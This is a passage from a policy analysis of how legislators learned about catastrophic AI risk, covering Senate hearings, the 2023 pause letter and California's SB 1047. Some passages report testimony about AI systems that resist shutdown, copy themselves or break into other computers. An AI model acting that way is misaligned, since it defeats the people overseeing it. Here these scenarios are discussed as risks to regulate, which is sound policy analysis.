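It may matter who gives the briefing. When Zelizer repeated the experiment in 2016, the head of a veterans' interest group briefed some of the legislators in his place. Zelizer's *Supplementary Materials for "Is Position-Taking Contagious?"* (2018) estimates that those briefings raised cosponsorship by only 0.7 points, with a standard error of 3.6. They could therefore have reduced cosponsorship, or raised it by more than Zelizer's own briefings did. Zelizer also did not observe the meetings. The result is still worth taking seriously because legislators may discount what they hear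 from someone who wants a particular outcome. On AI, that description fits both company lobbyists and the campaigners who have briefed British parliamentarians face to face on superintelligence.

### Relying on better-informed colleagues

Legislators often adopt the position of a trusted colleague who knows more, a practice political scientists call cue-taking. It is hard to measure because legislators mostly trust people who resemble them, and two like-minded friends would often vote the same way without discussing the vote.

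Zelizer got around this problem because most of the legislators shared office suites. He chose at random whom to brief, so some unbriefed legislators had an officemate who had been briefed on a bill and others did not. Across the two years combined, a briefing raised a legislator's own cosponsorship by 4.5 points, and a briefing for an officemate raised it by 3.5 points. The second effect is 79% of the first, so he gained about eight cosponsors through officemates for every ten he won directly. When both officemates were briefed on the same bill, the effect was 11.8 points, more than the sum of the two separate effects.

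The 79% figure is much less certain than it looks. Analysed alone, the first year's data show no effect from an officemate's briefing, while the second year's show an effect of 6.4 points. Zelizer designed only the second experiment to detect cue-taking, which is a reason to give it more weight, but the combined result still depends heavily on one year in one legislature. In the Niskanen interview, Zelizer put the ratio at about 60%.

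Cue-taking also depended on whether a decision was due. For bills that reached the floor, a briefed officemate raised cosponsorship by 8.6 points, compared with 0.3 points for bills that died in committee. Zelizer (2019) notes in *When one state legislator changes their position, expect others to follow* that the effect appeared only from about the tenth week of a fourteen-week session. Legislators apparently look to a colleague only when they have to take a position, so they have little reason to ask about a risk that never comes to a vote.

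There is evidence of the same habit in Congress, where members have more staff and the issues are often more contentious. In *Expertise, Networks, and Interpersonal Influence in Congress*, Fong studied members who joined a committee midway through a session because someone had died, resigned or moved. A new committee member soon learns more about the committee's subjects. Colleagues who had often cosponsored that member's bills then voted with the member on those subjects about four more times a session than they had before. The effect was larger between members of different parties, who had more disagreements left to resolve.

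Fong estimates that such cues, across all committees, account for between 5.4% and 31.5% of voting decisions from 1979 to 2015. The range is wide because Fong extrapolates the total from a small number of mid-session appointments. Fong also assumes that the new members acquired expertise, whereas Zelizer supplied the information himself.

These studies suggest that a legislature can act on technical knowledge that most of its members lack, provided that a few members acquire it and the others trust them. Informing those few takes meetings and time, but far less than teaching everyone. However, legislators who follow a colleague's cue get the conclusion without the reasons for it. If that colleague has heard only from a company, or only from a campaign group, everyone who follows the cue picks up its slant without knowing it. On catastrophic risk, much would therefore depend on which experts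 the colleague had heard from. Knowledgeable colleagues may also be scarce, if other legislators feel as poorly informed about AI as the local officials did.

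## The warnings of 2023 and the Senate hearings that followed

In the spring of 2023, well-known scientists and company heads were warning of catastrophic AI risk in public, so legislators no longer needed a briefing to hear about it. Several of these scientists and executives then testified before a Senate subcommittee. The records of its hearings show how senators understood the warnings and what they wanted to do about them.

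### The pause letter and Hinton's departure

The first warning came about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute dated 22 March 2023, asked developers to stop training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It did not ask for a halt to AI research in general. The letter said the pause should include all key developers and be verifiable by outsiders, and that governments should impose a moratorium if the companies did not agree quickly. Developers and independent experts were to use the time to write shared safety rules. The concerns in the letter ranged from propaganda and lost jobs to "loss of control of our civilization".

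The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, counted 27,565 signatures by 5 May. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize; Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook; and Elon Musk. Three researchers at DeepMind also signed, as did the head of Stability AI, a smaller developer. The institute's list of prominent signatories does not include the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic, which would have had to do most of the pausing.

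The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) says that institute staff wrote the letter in consultation with Bengio, Russell and the heads of several campaign groups. The other signatories saw it only when the institute invited them to sign. Someone shared the letter before its planned release, and people maliciously added false names. The letter did not define "more powerful than GPT-4". The institute suggested training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, as a workable measure, but it proposed no figure.

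In May, Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, announced that he was leaving Google. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reports that he wanted to speak freely and feared that AI could have devastating effects. Politicians who suspected the industry of exaggerating its products' power had less reason to suspect Hinton of doing so after he left Google.

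### Altman before the Senate

On 16 May Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. Its chair, Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, opened the hearing by playing a statement that ChatGPT had written, read by software that imitated his voice. In the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), Altman suggests that the government might require licences and tests for models above a threshold of capability. Christina Montgomery of IBM disagreed and argued for regulating particular uses of AI, "not regulating the technology itself". Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who had signed the pause letter, wanted independent scientists to examine AI systems before companies released them.

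Blumenthal then read out Altman's earlier remark that superhuman machine intelligence was probably "the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He suggested that Altman "may have had in mind the effect on jobs", which Blumenthal called his own biggest nightmare. Altman did not correct him. He talked about employment and described GPT-4 as "a tool, not a creature". Marcus objected that employment was not Altman's worst fear, and that Altman had never told the senators what was. Altman then said his worst fear was that the industry could "cause significant harm to the world", according to CBS News' *Father of ChatGPT*.

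The chair of the subcommittee had a sentence about the end of humanity in front of him and, though he was paying close attention, took it to be about unemployment. Altman's answer was also vague enough that a listener could still have thought he meant fraud or election interference.

Other senators had other priorities. Josh Hawley of Missouri, the subcommittee's senior Republican, asked whether AI would turn out more like the printing press or the atom bomb. But the headline of his office's press release, *Hawley Co-Chairs A.I. Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing* (2023), mentions election integrity and company liability. The law firm Akin Gump's *Senate Judiciary OpenAI Hearing* (2023) highlighted a discussion among senators from both parties of a national AI regulator, which Altman supported.

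### The extinction statement and the July hearing

Two weeks later, on 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did Altman and the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Unlike the pause letter, the statement called for no specific action, so company leaders could endorse it without changing their plans. This helps to explain both why so many prominent people signed it and why it was later met with suspicion.

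The subcommittee met again on 25 July to hear Bengio, Russell and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. By then Blumenthal no longer took warnings of extinction to be about jobs. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's volume on this hearing, *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), he speaks of "potentially even human extinction" and of systems that resist being turned off. He said that the image of an AI out of control riveted his constituents, and that the witnesses' written testimony had reinforced those fears. He had concluded that the country needed a new agency, which would also invest in research on countermeasures.

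Amodei focused on biological weapons. Anthropic and outside biosecurity experts had spent six months studying whether AI could help people make them, and found that existing tools could supply some of the knowledge that would-be makers lacked, "albeit incompletely and unreliably". He extrapolated from those tools and saw a substantial risk that AI would supply all of it within two to three years. By 2025 several developers could no longer rule out that their own models could help someone make such weapons.

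Bengio and Russell spoke mainly about control. Russell asked how people could keep power forever over entities more powerful than themselves, and proposed an off switch that operators would have to use if a system copied itself or broke into other computers. Bengio wanted licences, audits and much more safety research. He told the senators that the right regulation might reduce the probability of a "rogue AI" by "maybe a factor of 100", according to IAPP, a privacy professionals' association. That estimate is hard to check because nobody has measured the probability.

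Hawley heard the same testimony, but for him "the true nightmare" was one, two or three corporations controlling AI. He could support strict regulation for that reason without accepting anything Russell had said about control.

### What governments did

No government imposed the moratorium. On 29 March, as news of the letter spread, the British government published an AI plan that would "avoid heavy-handed legislation which could stifle innovation" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2023). The European Union was already negotiating its AI Act, which it completed in 2024. The letter did prompt some requests for action that week. A campaign group asked the US Federal Trade Commission to stop new GPT releases, and UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education and science, urged governments to adopt its ethical framework for AI.

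In July 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from seven companies, on matters such as security testing and transparency. Blumenthal thanked the president and, in the same speech, called the commitments "unspecific and unenforceable". In October President Biden signed an executive order that, among many other things, required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

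Britain's position changed the most. *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how societies assess extreme risks, notes that the question of whether AI endangers humanity had reached both the White House and 10 Downing Street by the time of the AI Safety Summit. Britain hosted the summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration acknowledging that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. They agreed to cooperate on research and to meet again, but accepted no limits on what anyone could build. Britain also set up the institute that now tests frontier models.

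Congress did less than some of its own members had asked for. When Altman testified, PBS reported no immediate sign that Congress would write sweeping rules, and it did not. Blumenthal and Hawley introduced a bill to deny AI companies the legal immunity that protects social media platforms, but it did not become law. Congress also did not create licences for developers, although Altman, Bengio and Blumenthal had all proposed them.

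### Leach's study of six hearings

The subcommittee heard 15 hours of testimony over six hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examines how witnesses and senators talked about the technology. Leach tabulated the witnesses and the interests they represented, then grouped passages of one to six lines into broad themes and wrote memos on the understandings of AI that speakers shared. She argues that industry witnesses supplied three of these understandings and senators adopted them.

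Her account of who testified is inconsistent. She writes that 21 people did, but also that industry representatives made up "ten of sixteen participants". Her appendix names 21 witnesses, and the number from industry depends on the definition:

| Who counts as industry | Witnesses | Share of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Those whom Leach labels only as technology industry | 8 | 38% |
| Also Marcus and Bengio, whom she labels as academia and industry | 10 | 48% |
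| Also three former technology company staff or advisers | 13 | 62% |

Her statement that witnesses "overwhelmingly represent the technology industry" is too strong. Industry was the largest single group, but it had a majority only under the broadest definition, which counts two signatories of the pause letter as industry. The witnesses also included four people from journalism and broadcasting who testified at a hearing about news.

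The first shared understanding is that AI will bring vast benefits. In May 2023 Altman told senators that OpenAI hoped to build tools that could help cure cancer and address climate change, but said current systems could not do so. In July Blumenthal listed curing cancer and helping to stop climate change among AI's "enormously productive uses". Leach points out that Blumenthal left out Altman's qualification about current systems. But Blumenthal had already mentioned "the promises of curing cancer" in his opening remarks at the May hearing, before Altman spoke, so he did not get the idea from that testimony.

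Some of Leach's quotations also end too early. She quotes Senator Dick Durbin on AI's "enormous" positive potential, but not his next remark, that the danger is "profound, as well". She quotes Russell's estimate that human-level AI would be worth at least $14 quadrillion, but leaves out Alan Turing's warning, which Russell cited next, that people should expect such machines to take control. Both men were weighing benefits against dangers, but her excerpts make them sound like enthusiasts.

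The second understanding is that AI is inevitable. Senator Cory Booker said at the first hearing that "there's no way to put this genie in the bottle", and William Dally, chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia, told the subcommittee at the third that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle". Leach presents Booker as echoing the industry, but Booker spoke before Dally, so if either borrowed the metaphor from the other, it was Dally.

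Blumenthal's view of a pause is her best evidence. In July he said of the pause some experts wanted, "I don't think it's going to happen". He reasoned that AI had become a gold rush with no rules and few law enforcers. Two of the three witnesses before him, Bengio and Russell, had signed the pause letter, but neither asked for a pause in his opening statement.

A gold rush makes it unlikely that companies will stop by themselves, but it does not mean that a government could not stop them. As a senator, Blumenthal could help write the rules he said were missing. Leach is right that a belief in inevitability narrowed what he would consider. But both he and Altman had proposed licences, so she goes too far when she says that neither would consider regulation to slow development. Blumenthal ruled out a pause but still wanted a regulator with the power to enforce its rules.

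Leach calls the third understanding "AI nationalism", the belief that American companies are building technology that carries American values and must stay ahead of rivals. At the first hearing Altman said that powerful AI needed democratic values and that "U.S. leadership is critical". Senator Chris Coons later worried that China wanted AI to reinforce "the core values of the Chinese Communist Party", and asked how to promote AI that strengthens open societies. Because Altman spoke first, the timing fits industry influence better here than it does for the genie. But senators had plenty of other reasons to worry about China and probably didn't need Altman to suggest it.

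Leach coded the hearings alone, so her judgments can't be compared with a second reader's, and she does not count how often each theme appeared. She also began from a critical position, holding that AI models copy and do not learn, and she looked specifically for ideas that served the industry. A different reader might have added a fourth shared understanding, that AI could be catastrophically dangerous. Bengio, Russell and Amodei all said so in July, and Blumenthal agreed. Amodei runs an AI company, so senators learned about catastrophic risk partly from industry testimony.

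Her study is more persuasive about what the hearings left out. Senators mostly discussed how companies should build and release AI, and seldom whether they should build the most powerful systems at all. Company witnesses had no reason to raise the second question, and the scientists who had raised it in the letter mostly proposed measures the subcommittee might pass.

### The objection that extinction talk is a distraction

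Leach is one of several critics who think that dramatic predictions about AI, hopeful or frightening, divert attention from the harm AI already does. In June 2023 the editors of the journal Nature urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". They argued that fear of a superhuman machine encourages countries to race to build one and lets a small group of technology executives dominate the debate. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru called the extinction narrative a diversion by people who were investing heavily in AI companies. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute said the narrative "takes the focus away from things that are really important right now".

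An article in The Wire Science raises the same suspicion, asking "why Dr Frankenstein is holding the pitchfork". One answer it offers is that a company sacrifices far less by warning of a hypothetical threat than by paying for the harm it already causes. This would explain why company heads signed the extinction statement, but not why Hinton and Bengio did. Commercial interest can also discourage such warnings. Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, wanted the debate to focus on current problems and was sceptical of speculative predictions about AI.

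The objection contains two claims that need different evidence. The first is that talk of extinction is hype that makes AI look powerful and attracts money. Swoboda and colleagues concede that investment in generative AI rose about eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, but think ChatGPT explains the rise more simply than the warnings do. That is plausible, though the warnings may also have contributed to a lesser extent. Risto Uuk, a co-author, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter.

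The other claim, that the warnings crowd out concern about present harms, is easier to test. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. One group read five headlines and short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity, a second read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the manner of the New York Times.

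As one would expect, the headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. If the distraction claim were true, the same headlines should also have lowered people's ratings of immediate harms. The table shows the effect on those ratings, with p-values adjusted for the large number of hypotheses tested.

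| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Effect of existential-risk headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | First | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | Third | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them (1–10) | Third | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1–10) | Second | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1–10) | Third | +0.07 | 0.71 |
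| Impact if they occur (1–10) | Second | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact if they occur (1–10) | Third | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven effects are in the opposite direction to what the critics predict, although only one of those six is statistically significant. The exception, the fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment, narrowly missed significance and did not recur in the larger third experiment. People in every group of the third experiment also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. In a University of Zurich statement, Hoes concludes only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

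These results are good evidence about newspaper readers but weaker evidence about legislatures. Participants rated each kind of risk separately, so they could give high ratings to both, whereas a committee has limited time for hearings and may have to choose between the two risks. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people ascribe human qualities to AI, similarly treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but describes the effects on political agendas, funding and regulators' attention as an open question.

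The Senate hearings offer a small test of that question. In July, three witnesses described biological attacks and loss of control, and Blumenthal's first question to all of them was about threats to the 2024 election. Two of the next four hearings dealt with journalism and election deepfakes. Swoboda and colleagues similarly observe that Biden's executive order covered bias, fraud and job losses. They concede that some trade-offs may exist, for instance between cleaning biased training data and working on future systems. But in this subcommittee at least, present harms easily kept senators' attention, while more distant dangers had to compete for it with the next election.

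### Before and after a talk at Harvard

The participants in those experiments saw a few headlines, while the people surveyed in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) listened to the argument for about an hour. They attended a book talk at Harvard University on 11 March by Nate Soares, who co-wrote the study. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligence would kill everyone. He spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

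About 180 people attended, and 89 answered the survey both before and after. They estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, assuming companies could proceed largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, which the paper reports as a rise from 50% to 70%. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median's increase looks larger because the answer choices were wide, so it rose 20 points when the middle respondent moved up one range. Of the 89, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 did not change it.

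The people who knew least about the subject changed their estimates most. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered it and none raised it. Ten people are too few to establish anything, but the result fits Field's survey, in which short warning texts barely changed the opinions of people with machine-learning experience. Newcomers also became more confident in their answers after hearing one advocate and one questioner.

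This audience had chosen to spend an evening on a book with an alarming title. Even before the talk, 93% agreed with the extinction statement, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median probability of 5% on a similar question. The audience's initial views are therefore weak evidence of what other people think, and people who came out of curiosity may be easier to persuade than people who stayed away.

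The study also had no comparison group. Some respondents may have raised their answers because they could tell what the speaker hoped for, although the survey was anonymous. Half the audience did not complete both surveys, and Kestin and Soares did not survey the audience again weeks later. Soares had an obvious interest in the result.

For anyone who briefs politicians, the shift among newcomers is the most interesting finding, since many legislators know little about the subject. But Zelizer's briefings worked mainly on legislators who already tended to support the bill's sponsor, which is a reason for caution. The two results are compatible if everyone who came to Harvard was already willing to listen. A legislator who attends such a talk because an aide scheduled it may react differently.

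## California's SB 1047 and the industry arguments over it

Congress never enacted the licensing that Altman and Blumenthal had proposed, but in August 2024 California's legislature passed a bill aimed directly at catastrophic AI risk. State senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, had published an outline in September 2023 and introduced the bill, SB 1047, the following February. The state Senate passed an early version by 32 votes to 1, and the Assembly passed the amended bill by 49 to 15, according to Wiener's office. Governor Newsom vetoed it a month later. Companies, investors and campaigners had told politicians and the public that summer what the bill would do, and anyone can now compare their claims with its text.

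### What the bill required

As sent to Newsom, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to a model only if its training took more than 10^26 calculations and cost more than $100 million in computing power. It also covered models made by fine-tuning such a model (training it further on new data) with at least 3 × 10^25 calculations costing more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency would have updated the computing thresholds every year. Wiener (2024) wrote in July that no publicly released model had yet reached 10^26.

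The bill was meant to prevent "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It also included harm on that scale from a model that acted with little human oversight, if the same act by a person would be a serious crime. The definition therefore covered some forms of loss of control as well as misuse. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

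Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety plan and publish it with trade secrets removed. Before releasing the model, the developer had to test whether it could cause critical harm and take reasonable care to prevent such harm. The developer could not release the model if an unreasonable risk remained. The developer also had to hire an outside auditor every year, report safety incidents to the state Attorney General within 72 hours, and let employees report dangers without retaliation.

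The bill would have let the Attorney General sue a developer that broke these rules. If the violation harmed people or property or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30% for later violations. For the cheapest covered model, those limits would have been about $10 million and $30 million. To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would have considered the quality of its safety plan, whether it had followed the plan, and how the plan compared with those of similar developers.

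Several of these terms date from August 2024, when Wiener accepted amendments in an Assembly committee. THE Journal's *California AI Regulation Bill Moves to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) lists the main ones. They removed criminal penalties and a proposed regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with the more familiar legal duty of reasonable care. The final bill instead gave some of the division's work to an existing agency and created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models.

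### The claims against the bill

Y Combinator, which funds and trains start-ups, organised a letter warning that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software", as Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* reports. The bill did contain a criminal penalty at that stage, because developers had to certify their safety measures under penalty of perjury. But perjury in California requires knowingly making a false statement, as Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) points out, so an honest failure to foresee misuse would not have qualified.

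The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) made a more careful version of the argument. It conceded that perjury requires willfulness, but said executives would have to swear to inherently imprecise estimates of risk and might fear prosecution if they left out a risk. This was a reasonable objection to the wording, but a much less serious one than the claim that people could be jailed for a misuse they had not foreseen. The August amendments replaced the criminal penalty with a civil one before the bill reached Newsom.

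The argument about open-source models, whose weights anyone can download, had more substance. Fei-Fei Li, a prominent AI researcher at Stanford University, said the shutdown requirement would kill open-source AI, because a developer cannot switch off copies on other people's computers. Wiener had already told Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz in July that a recent amendment made it "crystal clear" that the requirement ended once a model left the developer's possession. But the amended text applied the words "controlled by a developer" only to copies and modified versions, not to the original model, as Andreessen Horowitz pointed out. The August amendments applied them to the original model as well.

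Even then, releasing a model's weights carried a legal risk. According to Brookings, a determined person could strip the safeguards from a leading open model in 45 minutes for less than $2.50, so a company that released a dangerous model's weights might have struggled to show that it had taken reasonable care. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* describes critics' worry that companies such as Meta would stop releasing weights, which would hurt start-ups that cannot afford to train their own models. The extent of the legal risk was unclear because the final definition of a modified version, read literally, left out any copy that someone had fine-tuned for $10 million or less, which was probably a drafting mistake.

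SB 1047 could have deterred companies from releasing the weights of the very largest AI models, though it would not have banned open-source AI or affected models below its thresholds. People worried about catastrophic misuse saw this deterrent as a benefit. Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024), which develop or share open-source AI, supported Wiener's general aim, but the deterrent was one reason they asked him for changes.

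Critics also said that the bill would burden start-ups. According to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, an early version defined covered models by computing power, with no minimum cost. Smaller firms could therefore have been covered as computing got cheaper. Wiener responded by adding the $100 million condition. Andreessen Horowitz objected that many AI start-ups raise more than that. This is true, but a company that can spend $100 million on computing power for one model is not a small business in the usual sense.

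The firm was right that fine-tuning had no minimum cost before August, but it misread the threshold. It warned that at least three existing models already exceeded 3 × 10^25 calculations, but that figure covered training the models from scratch. The bill counted only the calculations used to fine-tune a model that was already covered. The firm also claimed that the law would apply to "anyone who has access to a covered model and modifies it in any way". But the duties fell on developers, and a start-up that made small changes to someone else's model was not a developer under the bill. Start-ups could still have suffered indirectly, for instance if a court had ordered the shutdown of a model they relied on.

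The last major claim was that companies would leave California. Y Combinator said that firms elsewhere would be free of the bill's burden. Wiener answered that the bill covered any developer doing business in the state, wherever its headquarters were. But the bill's definition of a developer did not mention business in California or any other link to the state. Andreessen Horowitz argued that courts presume a state law applies only within the state, so companies could avoid the bill by moving, though no court ever had to decide the question.

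Wiener's reading seems more plausible for a company that sells its models to Californians, because moving its offices would not end those sales. Researchers at leading AI companies told The American Prospect that the idea of an exodus was "bullshit" and "complete nonsense". A company could more easily have withheld its models from California, as Meta had just withheld one from Europe, but it would have lost customers in the world's fifth-largest economy.

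### The claims for the bill

Supporters also misdescribed the bill. Wiener wrote in July that the Attorney General could sue "if and only if" a developer neglected its safety duties and a catastrophe then occurred, but the Attorney General could also seek an injunction (a court order to do or stop something) before any harm occurred. Anthropic (2024) noted that this power survived the August amendments in a narrower form. Brookings, which set out to correct misrepresentations, made a similar mistake when it wrote that the state could now sue only once critical harm was imminent or had occurred. The final bill attached that kind of condition to the largest fines, but not to injunctions.

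Wiener was partly right to call the bill a "light touch" that wrote existing promises into law. The largest developers had made voluntary commitments to the White House, and several had safety policies like the ones the bill required. But Anthropic told Newsom that some companies had not adopted such policies and that others were vague about them. The bill also went well beyond voluntary promises, with annual outside audits, fines and a ban on releasing unreasonably risky models.

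He correctly claimed that the bill required no licence and would not apply to the great majority of start-ups. He also wrote that the liability it created was much narrower than under existing law, which lets anyone harmed by an AI model sue its developer. In that comparison, he left out that the bill added to existing liability and gave the Attorney General new grounds to sue and new penalties to seek.

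### Where the companies stood

OpenAI and Anthropic both sent letters about the bill on 21 August and reached opposite conclusions. OpenAI (2024) opposed it. The company did not deny that AI could contribute to biological or nuclear weapons, but argued that federal agencies with the relevant experts should handle such dangers. It warned that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation, weaken the country's position against China and drive engineers out of California. It also repeated a warning from Representative Zoe Lofgren, a Silicon Valley Democrat, that companies might withhold models from the state. Fifteen months earlier, Altman had told senators that the most capable models might need a government licence.

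Anthropic, which had asked for changes in July, told Newsom that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. It expected serious misuse of AI to become possible in as little as one to three years and doubted that Congress would act in time, which countered OpenAI's argument for waiting for federal action. Brookings thought the changes to enforcement that Anthropic had obtained significantly weakened the bill's protection. Anthropic also said the opposition was strong partly because the bill's backers had paid too little attention to unnecessary burdens until late in the process.

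Meta opposed the bill. One of its executives wrote in a letter that the bill would create "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. The complaint was partly fair, because methods for testing dangerous abilities were immature, but supporters could answer that a legal duty would give companies a reason to improve them. Google and Microsoft also wrote to legislators. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) reports that the three companies said little about the bill's whistleblower protections.

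Investors campaigned hardest against the bill. Andreessen Horowitz set up a website that claimed the bill would "let China take the lead on AI development" and provided a form letter for voters to send to their representatives. The National Venture Capital Association asked Newsom to veto the bill (NVCA, 2024). Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator presented themselves as defenders of small technology companies, but both had invested in OpenAI, and Marc Andreessen sat on Meta's board.

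Elon Musk, who ran the AI developer xAI and had warned about AI for at least a decade, endorsed the bill days before the final votes. Dan Hendrycks, who advised xAI on safety and had helped write the bill, had spoken to him about it shortly before. Musk's endorsement complicates the view that each company's position followed its commercial interest, because the law would have applied to xAI's largest models too. He may still have had a commercial motive, since a rule that binds every leading developer may benefit one that is trying to catch up.

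Some opponents denied the danger altogether. In *SB 1047 passes amidst growing chorus of opposition*, published by the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, an official of the group accused legislators of relying on "science fiction fantasies". Most of the large developers avoided this argument. OpenAI would have found it hard to make because its chief executive had signed the extinction statement.

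Eight California Democrats in Congress, including Lofgren, asked Newsom to veto the bill, and former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi also opposed it. In a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats, Lofgren wrote that much of the bill lacked "a sound evidentiary basis", though she liked its whistleblower protections. In a second letter from the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), the critics welcomed the August amendments but still found substantial problems.

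### How the polls disagreed

Both sides told Newsom that the public agreed with them. The California Chamber of Commerce, a business group, promoted *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024), a poll by Adam Rosenblatt of the firm Bold Decision. It found that 46% of likely voters opposed SB 1047 and 28% supported it. *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024), a YouGov poll for Economic Security Project Action, a group allied with one of the bill's sponsors, found 78% support.

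The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that favours regulation, ran several polls of its own. After critics attacked its earlier questions, it wrote a new set with Dean Ball, a researcher sceptical of the bill. *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reports the results.

| Poll | Respondents | What the question mentioned | Support | Oppose |
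|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic Security Project Action, September | 1,136 US registered voters | Safety tests and examples of catastrophe, with no opposing argument | 78% | 12% |
| AIPI with Ball, September | 1,018 likely California voters | Weapons and cyberattacks on one side, harm to open-source AI and competition on the other | 62% | 25% |
| Rosenblatt, August | 1,005 likely California voters | Fines on small start-ups, "state bureaucrats" and lost jobs, with no mention of safety | 28% | 46% |

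Sampling error would account for only about five points of the 34-point difference in support between the two California polls. The August amendments came between the polls, but they do not explain the difference either, because support was already 65% in AIPI's *Poll* from early August, before the amendments. The wording must explain most of it. Rosenblatt's respondents read that AI could create up to 11 million jobs in California, and immediately afterwards that small start-ups might pay tens of millions of dollars in fines, which the bill's thresholds made practically impossible. Even so, fewer than half opposed the bill.

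Economic Security Project Action's question left out every cost and critic, and its sample was national, so the poll is weak evidence of what Californians thought. The joint poll is the best of the three, but its question left out the arguments investors used most, which were about start-ups and companies leaving the state.

Wording also changed which level of government people preferred. When Rosenblatt asked simply whether AI policy was best addressed at the federal or state level, 51% chose federal and 25% chose state. AIPI and Ball asked whether California should take the lead if Congress remained inactive, or whether only the federal government should act, to avoid a patchwork of confusing laws. In that poll, 47% wanted California to lead and 34% preferred federal action alone.

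These comparisons show that wording matters, but they cannot show which industry argument works best, because the polls differed in many ways. Testing that would require an experiment that randomly divided one sample and gave each group a single argument, such as innovation, the patchwork or China. Schiff and Schiff came closest with their emails to state legislators, but they measured attention, not support for a law. A politician reading the rival polls in 2024 could safely conclude only that most voters had no firm opinion of SB 1047, since a few sentences could turn majority support into plurality opposition.

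### Newsom's veto

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) rejected two of the industry's main arguments. He disagreed with "those who say there's no problem here to solve" and said a California-only approach might well be warranted if Congress did not act. He did not repeat the claims about prison, open-source models or companies leaving the state.

His first objection was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that smaller, specialised ones might be as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that it applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not people used the model in high-risk settings or with sensitive data. Finally, he wanted rules based on an empirical analysis of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

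Newsom's objections support different changes to the bill. If small models are also dangerous, a law should cover more developers, which is the opposite of what most of the bill's opponents wanted. His point about high-risk settings makes sense for AI that screens job applicants or runs a power plant, but less so for catastrophic misuse, because someone planning a biological attack might get help from an ordinary chatbot. His request for evidence is stronger, given how little anyone could measure in 2024, but it raises the evidence dilemma again. Newsom himself wrote that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

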